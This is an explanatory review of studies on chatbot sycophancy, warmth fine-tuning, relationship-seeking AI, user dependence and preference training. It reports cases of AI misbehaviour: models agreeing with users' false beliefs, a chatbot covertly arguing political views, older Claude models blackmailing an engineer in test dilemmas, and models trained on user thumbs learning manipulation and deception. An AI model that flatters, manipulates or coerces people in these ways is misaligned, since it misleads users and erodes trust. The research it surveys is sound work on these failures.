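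In the fifth study, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three chatbots, which were unlabelled, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Preferences formed after such short conversations may not last.

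### Varying how much an AI seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether such preferences last. They varied the AI's "relationship-seeking" behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the model was. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers replaced the activations *h* with *h* + λ*v*, where the steering vector *v* is a fixed list of numbers and λ sets the dose. They trained *v* on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, so that adding *v* made the relationship-seeking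 reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely. The doses ran from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's usual manner) to +1.

Users can easily change a model's manner when it comes from a prompt. When simulated users requested a change of style, such as "act more like a tool", prompted models moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25.

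The steering also changed how much the model agreed with people. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5. These doses are slightly beyond the range that participants in the main trials encountered. The results therefore combine the effects of a friendlier manner and more agreement.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a subject (either personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares positive doses with negative ones on 100-point scales.

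| Rating | Average difference | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell at all doses, faster at higher ones |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose at all doses, faster at higher ones |

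On average, liking and attachment moved in opposite directions. Over time, people liked the relationship-seeking versions less and the distant ones more, so first-session ratings, which developers often use in training, overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later.

Kirk and colleagues report no direct rating of trust. Helpfulness is the closest outcome to performance trust, and it barely differed between the relationship-seeking and distant versions. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. The reliance score combined whether participants had used the AI's information or advice that week with whether they wanted to consult it between sessions, so it mixes behaviour with desire.

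The conversation topic had a larger effect. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, even though they rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful. People may come to depend on an AI without thinking better of it. But the difference could also arise because personal conversations, such as one about a difficult boss, produce more advice to act on than policy debates do.

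The evidence that attachment grew is weaker than it looks in the table. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. The question was whether people were sad that their conversations "are finished this week", which in the last week meant finished for good. People may have been reacting to the end of the study rather than becoming steadily more attached.

To test behaviour, the researchers offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. After a month, 44 per cent accepted. The odds of accepting were about twice as high as in a second trial where people had only one session with the AI, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. Goodbyes were most common at a moderate level of friendliness but also fairly common at the coldest level, so the average difference between friendly and distant versions was not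 significant.

Kirk and colleagues also found that liking fell while sadness at parting grew in 23 per cent of participants, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. However, liking fell in 41 per cent of all participants and sadness grew in 68 per cent, so about 28 per cent would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The lower actual figure suggests that liking and attachment tended to move together within individuals, even though the averages diverged.

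The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Relationship-seeking AI raised the odds of the dependency pattern by 28 per cent, or about one extra case for every 23 people. The classification used only the direction of each person's trends, so a slight change counted as much as a large one.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of about 0.28, already fairly near the peak. Four weeks with relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health.

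### Why feeling understood rose in one study and fell in the other

In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt increasingly understood over three weeks, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the feeling declined over four weeks.

One explanation is that agreement keeps its appeal longer than a friendly manner does. A chatbot that takes the user's side on a different problem each time gives them something new, while its jokes and stories about itself may become repetitive. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because users' sense of being understood also rose with the neutral chatbot in the first study and fell with the cold versions in the second.

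Differences in the set-up probably matter too. Everyone in the first study discussed personal problems and rated the chatbot after each conversation. In the second, participants gave weekly ratings, and half of them debated policy with an AI that argued for one side. Memory is an unlikely explanation, because people in the first study felt increasingly understood even though the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, and giving the AI a memory in the second study mostly had no effect.

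### Voice, topic and heavy use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied dependence more directly. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The final analysis covers 981 people.

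Emotional dependence, a strong form of attachment, meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at separation from it. It averaged only 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week. The table shows differences in dependence at the end of the study, adjusted for its earlier level.

| Comparison | Coefficient for emotional dependence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.11 | Random assignment |
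| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.07 | Random assignment |
| Personal instead of freely chosen topics | −0.06 | Random assignment |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.10 | Correlation |
| Higher trust in the chatbot | +0.13 | Correlation |

The result for the engaging voice goes against the common fear that a more human-like chatbot makes people more dependent. But comparing voice with text doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, since classifiers rated 47 per cent of the chatbot's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one. The comparison between the two voices is the closest to a test of warmth, and their estimates differ by only 0.04.

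The first three rows also depend on an adjustment that weakens the benefit of random assignment. Fang and colleagues compared people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, but the assigned mode affected how long people used it. Those assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those assigned text averaged 4.4. If longer use increases dependence, the adjustment leaves part of the engaging voice's harm out of the estimate.

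It is unclear whether longer use increases dependence. Heavier users also ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people, even after accounting for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. But something like a break-up during the study could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not compare them with people who didn't.

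The link with trust has the same weakness. *The User-In-Context Framework* reports that baseline trust predicted dependence, but Fang and colleagues measured trust only in the final questionnaire. Trust may have led people to depend on the chatbot, or people who had come to need it may have been reluctant to call it untrustworthy. With a single measurement, the study also can't show whether trust rose or fell over the month.

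### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that people use every week can gradually change their opinions, as it should if familiarity lowers their guard. In this preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

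The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Users' opinions hardly changed over eight weeks, twice the length of the trial in which Kirk and colleagues found signs of attachment. This is good evidence that regular users don't simply adopt whatever views a familiar chatbot works into conversation.

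The study provides much less evidence about whether familiarity makes people easier to persuade, because the researchers varied the persuasion and not the familiarity. The third group had also used a chatbot for eight weeks before the open conversation. No group had the same conversation without those weeks of use, so the study can't show how much of the 21 points, if any, was due to familiarity. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to be new or long-standing users, then give both groups the same argument.

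The amount of argument probably also differed greatly. An economic policy may seldom come up when people ask for recipes or help with emails, but it is the only topic of a persuasive conversation. An AI that makes more factual claims tends to be more persuasive, so a large gap would be likely even if rapport had no effect.

Some of the effect of an open conversation also fades. In one of the large British experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If the same share of the 21 points remained, it would be 8 or 9 points, still far more than the covert chatbot's effect.

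Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. That seems right for politics but is less reassuring for personal advice, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner has started the conversation and wants an opinion.

### Who stays, and for how long

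People drop out of long studies, and they may differ from those who stay. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but only 981 completed the study, a loss of 61 per cent. They also excluded people who missed three days in a row or sent too few messages. If people who disliked the neutral voice tended to give up, those left in that group would be unusually fond of it, and the comparison between voices would be unfair.

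The other trials kept more of their participants, so dropout is less likely to have skewed their results. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 91 per cent of those who began the conversations reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between groups. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, 84 per cent of people with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations.

Novelty is harder to account for. Between the first session and the twentieth, relationship-seeking AI's advantage in engagement shrank by about 0.37 points per session. At that rate, it would have disappeared about 11 sessions later, roughly two weeks after the trial ended, and then reversed. It could just as well have levelled off at 3 points and stayed there for years. Four weeks of data are not enough to tell which would have happened, and the difference matters a lot for a product that people use every day.

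The trials also differ from normal use because participants were paid, and some would have abandoned the chatbot after a day if they hadn't been. In Fang and colleagues' study, the average participant used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

Studies of real companion users include such people, but these users chose to use the chatbot, and people with few friends have more reason to choose one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots. The researchers counted these 108 as having zero use and applied a statistical correction for the people who did not reply. The correction relies on assumptions about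 why people did not reply, and it can't show whether AI companionship made users less happy or whether unhappy people sought it out.

Experiments lasting many months are scarce, and the longest trial described here lasted eight weeks. Repeated measurements of trust are also uncommon. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some in a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns from 770 Italian adults, who took part in four waves and reported on persuasion after each session. Researchers could use it to check whether people whose trust rises in one wave are more open to persuasion in the next. Such a link would at least show that the rise in trust came first.

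## What training a model to be warm does to its answers

Models trained to sound warmer make more factual mistakes, but it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the warmth and how much from the training itself. The extra mistakes would matter more if people also accept wrong answers more readily from a warm chatbot, as Yazan and colleagues found in their quiz.

The main evidence is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the three-week study of agreeable advice.

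### How the researchers made models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. They filtered out explicit material, sorted the rest by type of request (factual, creative, advice and so on) and sampled equally from each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts.

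The researchers used these replies for warmth fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on warm examples until it writes the same way. They fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o). They checked the result with an automatic score based on how much more probable a reply is after the words "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. The scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

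Both versions answered questions from four tests. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the test. The table shows how much the error rate rose after warmth fine-tuning, averaged over the five models.

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
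| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The overall estimate, after adjusting for the test and the model, was 7.43 points. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's project page (2026), most models asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack say that it is a hoax, but a warm model might call it fascinating that coughing can sometimes provide relief.

### Sad users and mistaken users

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence to each question to show the user's mood, their relationship with the model, or the stakes. In some versions, the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief.

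| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Any emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Any remark about the relationship | 6.55 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness made the largest difference of any single context, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

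The main evidence that warmth makes models more sycophantic is that it raised error rates by 11 percentage points when users stated a false belief, compared with 7 on plain questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models made more mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer, and the same increase in the odds of an error adds more points where mistakes are already common. That may explain part of the difference. On plain questions, warmth fine-tuning multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5. The same multiplier would raise an error rate of 15 per cent to 21, but an error rate of 28 per cent to 37.

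The paper's summary gives a larger range for the rise in errors, 10 to 30 percentage points, and a news item from the Oxford Internet Institute describes the warmer chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate". This range seems to describe the worst-affected models and situations. The average rise was under 10 points in all four tests, and averages passed 10 only when the user was sad or stated a false belief. The models also differed greatly. The scale on a chart of the losses in each context runs to about 6 points for GPT-4o and about 25 for Qwen-32b. For a plain question, 7 points is the better guide. That is still a large effect, since errors rose by an average of 60 per cent relative to each test's original error rate.

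### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and general multiple-choice questions, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the latter. They also refused harmful requests about as often. This suggests that most of them had no general loss of knowledge or safeguards.

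The warm models also wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and shorter replies were slightly more likely to be wrong. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the context, the change in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was significant in 79 per cent of conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore does not inevitably make a model less accurate.

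However, the cold style may itself have improved accuracy, since a direct answer leaves less room for evasion. That improvement could hide damage caused by the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

Finally, they instructed three models to be warm instead of training them to be. Accuracy fell again, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief, but the effects were generally weaker and less consistent than with training. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, also found inconsistent effects. As their instructions to GPT-4o-mini became warmer, its score on school mathematics fell steadily from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the warmest instruction raised the mathematics score from 39 to 65 per cent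 but halved the score on medical reasoning.

### The same training without the warmth

Shi and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the original experiment. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on either the warm replies or the unaltered ones. The table shows the average change in each score across the three models, calculated from their results.

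| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7 points | −6 points |
| TriviaQA | −7 | −7 |
| MedQA | −5 | −5 |
| School mathematics | −13 | −8 |

Models trained without the warmth lost about as much accuracy as those trained with it. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and test questions. Training on long, rambling chats prepares a model poorly for short factual questions, whatever the tone of the chats.

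This seriously challenges the original finding, but there are three reasons not to treat it as a refutation. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and in the *Nature* study only the smallest model lost general knowledge. The *Nature* study's cold-style check used only its three larger models, which still performed well. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, so their training could do more damage.

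The format of the tests also matters. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which give a model little opportunity to soften or evade an answer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers.

Their experiment was a weak test of sycophancy. Before training, the three models already took the user's side on 94 to 96 per cent of the opinion questions, so warmth training had little room to raise the figure. They also tested the effect of emotion, using different training data. Adding emotional remarks around trivia questions lowered the warm Llama's score by 5 points and the untrained version's by 4. At least on this test, warmth fine-tuning did not make the model much more sensitive to a user's feelings.

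An informal follow-up, published as a forum post, suggests the opposite. Its author had GPT-4o write new replies to 2,500 real questions, then trained one version of a model on these replies as a control and other versions on the same replies with their style changed. Each version responded to a simulated user who grew increasingly deluded over ten steps, and another model judged the responses. The warm version went along with the delusions more than the control did, and the cold version did so less. Adding only a compliment to each reply seemed to make the model slightly worse, while adding only emojis made no clear difference.

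This follow-up used only nine conversation scripts, and the author thought the transcripts were more alike than different. In one, both the warm model and the control encouraged the user's moon rituals. The author also had trouble reproducing the original result on factual questions. When the user asserted a wrong answer, the model's replies improved about as often as they got worse. Some of the scoring also looked dubious. For example, on a TruthfulQA question about what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, the judge could mark a model wrong for replying that people tend to say it brings bad luck.

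These experiments suggest that warmth explains little of the accuracy that small models lose after a lot of this training. In larger models, warmth probably does some harm, especially in open conversation with a user who is mistaken. Training the larger models on the unaltered replies would give a much firmer answer.

### Why warmth might cost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that warmth and evasion go together in the human conversations that models learn from. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a friendship, so a model trained to sound friendly may pick up these habits too.

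The second explanation involves preference training, a later stage in which developers adjust a model towards the replies that human raters prefer. If raters preferred kind answers to correct ones, the model would have learned to favour kindness over correctness when the two conflict. Warmth fine-tuning would then strengthen that tendency.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the same warmth fine-tuning to a model before and after its preference training. If accuracy fell by the same amount each time, the link between warmth and inaccuracy probably came from the training text. If accuracy fell only after preference training, that would suggest the link came from the raters.

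Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) come close to this test in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, instruction tuning then trains it on example replies, and preference training follows. These are the averages for the three models.

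| Measure of sycophancy | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Affirms the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. This is evidence that the second explanation is not the main cause.

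This does not completely rule out the influence of human raters, though. Other AI models wrote many of the example replies used in instruction tuning, and those models had been through preference training, so raters' tastes could have been passed on through the replies. Within the preference data, the replies that raters chose also matched the models' internal pattern for sycophancy more closely than the replies they rejected. Yang and colleagues measured only sycophancy, and did not test whether making any of the versions warmer reduced accuracy.

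One of their observations fits the first explanation. The training data that most strongly activated the models' pattern for sycophancy tended to contain cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", while the data that activated it least was drier and more factual. The steering experiment by Kirk and colleagues also fits, since pushing a model towards a relationship-seeking manner sharply raised its sycophancy scores. Both results suggest that friendliness and agreement are linked inside these models, but neither shows where the link came from.

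A third possibility is that the model reacts to its own opening words. A language model chooses each word based on the text before it, so after writing "What a wonderful idea" it is more likely to give a supportive verdict. The forum post offers some support for this, because instructing a model to include compliments changed its behaviour more than training it to put a compliment before an otherwise unchanged reply. That training may have taught the model to ignore the compliment when writing the rest of the reply. A simple test would be to start the original model's replies with a warm sentence and let the model finish them. If the errors appeared without retraining, the opening would be enough to explain them.

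### Would the same thing happen in a commercial chatbot?

All five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024, which makes them old by current standards. Ibrahim and colleagues also used a simple form of training, in which the model only imitates examples, while commercial developers combine several methods and can test for accuracy as they go. The researchers accept that their results may overstate the risk for systems built that way, and that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice. But they argue that many companies building companion apps rely on simple fine-tuning, and they point to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew as a sign that the problem occurs in real products.

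The instructions for the warm rewrites, in a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), called for sincere reassurance and for "acknowledging and validating their feelings". A model that learns to validate users' feelings could easily learn to endorse their beliefs too, although the two are different. The experiment therefore tests a mixture of friendliness, informality, reassurance and validation, and only some of these may be harmful.

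Some rewritten replies may also have changed in substance. The researchers checked a random sample of 50, but if 2 per cent of all the rewritten replies had lost or softened a correction, a sample of that size would have contained none of them more than a third of the time.

Current models do show a related trade-off. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, talk to a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. A judge model scored separately whether the chatbot gave in and whether it responded properly to the user's feelings and circumstances. With ordinary instructions, the chatbots were often sycophantic but seldom cold. The researchers then tried one instruction that put accuracy first and another that asked for both firmness and warmth. These are the failure rates for two of the models.

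| Model and type of failure | Ordinary instructions | Accuracy first | Firm and warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, coldness | 5.5% | 41.8% | under 1% |
| GPT-6-Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra, coldness | 0.9% | 15.5% | under 1% |

Asking for accuracy alone made all eight models colder, five of them significantly. So the connection between warmth and agreement still holds in much newer systems. But the third instruction removed most of the sycophancy without reducing warmth, which suggests that a capable model can disagree kindly if asked to. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that instruction with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere.

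### Training models to be warm and honest

An instruction is easy to change or leave out, so developers would prefer a model that corrects people kindly by default. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

In a preliminary trial, Shi and colleagues trained one small model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and receives a score for each. They based the score mainly on empathy. The model became more empathetic but less honest, and its factual recall got worse.

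They had more success with examples. They built a set of 4,803 training questions that resembled the tests and gave each type of question its own tone: direct for mathematics, firm for users seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained the same models on warm replies to all the questions. The table shows the results on an honesty test, which checks whether pressure leads a model to contradict what it otherwise gives as true.

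| Model | Before training | Warm on every subject | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth made all three models less honest, which doesn't quite fit the paper's title. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because only the models in the last column were trained on firm replies to people who wanted agreement. On common misconceptions, the uniformly warm models did as well or slightly better.

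Adapting the tone still left the models very sycophantic. The best result was for Llama, which sided with the user on about 90 per cent of opinion questions, down from 96. Learning to be warm about grief and brisk about medicine also doesn't teach a model to handle the hardest case, in which one reply has to be both kind and unwelcome, such as telling a frightened patient that they are wrong.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied something closer to that case. They rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and the replies to be warm and calming, so that the training data paired warmth with resistance to pressure. All four models became warmer and produced harmful material less often than before. With ordinary warmth fine-tuning, two of the four became easier to talk into harmful answers, so the stable refusal rates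 in the *Nature* study may not hold for every model.

Their tests cover refusals, though, not factual corrections, and a refusal can be warm without being honest. In their example, a user asks for torture instructions, and the model apologises and says it isn't sure what the user means. This polite evasion is much the same behaviour that worries people about warm models.

Better training methods may be easier to find than this suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods for ten known faults, including sycophancy. The best methods reduced the faults, carried over to new tests and larger models, and outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers. But the agents aimed to improve safety scores while preserving general ability, not warmth, and the experiment with current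 chatbots shows that a model can become much less sycophantic by becoming cold.

A model made less sycophantic could become stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an intervention inside a model that greatly reduced its tendency to adopt a user's false claims but also made it less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. To disagree honestly, a model must distinguish good reasons from mere insistence, so a training method has to pass tests both when the user is right and when the user is wrong.

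### How far the lesson carries

A model that learns to correct people kindly in training may not do so in conversations unlike those it was trained on. Anthropic's researchers have reported both encouraging and discouraging results on whether such behavior carries over.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different fault, the tendency of older Claude models to misbehave in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better, cutting its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents that explained Claude's intended values also helped. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models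 with identical later training adopted different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

This suggests that a model may learn more about disagreeing warmly from an explanation of why correcting someone can be kind, followed by examples, than from thousands of sample corrections. None of these experiments tested that, and a rule against blackmailing someone is much clearer than a rule about when to contradict them.

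Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that has learned to correct medical myths gently might therefore still praise a hopeless business plan.

If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, warmth fine-tuning has the opposite problem, because training meant to change only a model's tone also changed its factual answers. Developers can't assume that training will change everything they want it to and nothing else. To find out what it changed, they have to test a warm model on subjects its training did not cover, with users who are upset, users who are mistaken and users who are right.

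## Whether ratings and products reward agreeable models

Ratings reward agreement, but only slightly on average, and much of the agreement they reward is with users who are right. The bias towards false agreement may be stronger when people rate replies to their own messages, which is the kind of feedback a company with a popular chatbot gets for free. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

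### How ratings become behaviour

Preference training usually has two steps. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives any reply a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, rA and rB:

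P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^-(rA - rB))

Suppose a user believes something false, and one reply corrects them while another agrees. In this invented example, being correct adds 1.0 to a reply's score and agreeing with the user adds 0.8. The correction scores 0.2 higher, so raters choose it 55 per cent of the time. If the raters can't check the facts, being correct adds only 0.3. The correction then scores 0.5 lower, and raters choose it only 38 per cent of the time.

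*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that the second step can turn a modest bias into a large one. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In an idealised version of the training, the chance of each reply grows in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

Suppose the chatbot in the example starts out correcting the false belief and agreeing with it equally often, and β is 4. If raters can't check the facts, training multiplies the odds of false agreement by e^(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. The chatbot then agrees 88 per cent of the time, although raters chose agreement only 62 per cent of the time. If raters can check the facts, the same training reduces false agreement from 50 to 31 per cent. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic,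 depending on what the raters can verify.

### What raters reward

The early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's human preference data on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 6 points corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24, much less than the 0.8 in the invented example.

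The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but it still scored lower 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary training, because the researchers chose each sycophantic reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Still, the difference between the two kinds of correction suggests that ratings penalise honest disagreement much less when it comes with reasons.

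Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not look anything up. Their choices fit the second case in the invented example, in which being correct raises ratings less because raters can't confirm it.

Later work by Meta researchers found a weaker and more uneven preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each reply was in three human preference datasets. The table compares the replies people preferred with the alternatives.

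| Source of the ratings | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid workers imagining themselves as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena: real users comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment: raters from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two sets and 52 per cent in the third. Part of that preference was justified, because agreeable replies also had an advantage when the user stated a correct fact.

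The datasets differed most when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts reward sycophancy more, because they often share the mistake in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the three sets also differ in their questions, instructions and models, so comparing them can't show whether it is right. A better test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers rate the same pairs of replies.

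Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers also drew several replies from a chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

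This helps explain why some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimised replies for the Claude 2 reward model. It also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most of the sycophancy in three small models was present before preference training. Preference training can amplify the tendency on some questions without being its main source.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using scores from an AI judge whose grading rules emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rules that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to produce this result. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes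 reduced it.

### Training on users' thumbs

Users rarely compare two replies side by side, but they do click thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if developers trained models directly on these clicks. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users, whose messages and ratings came from other language models.

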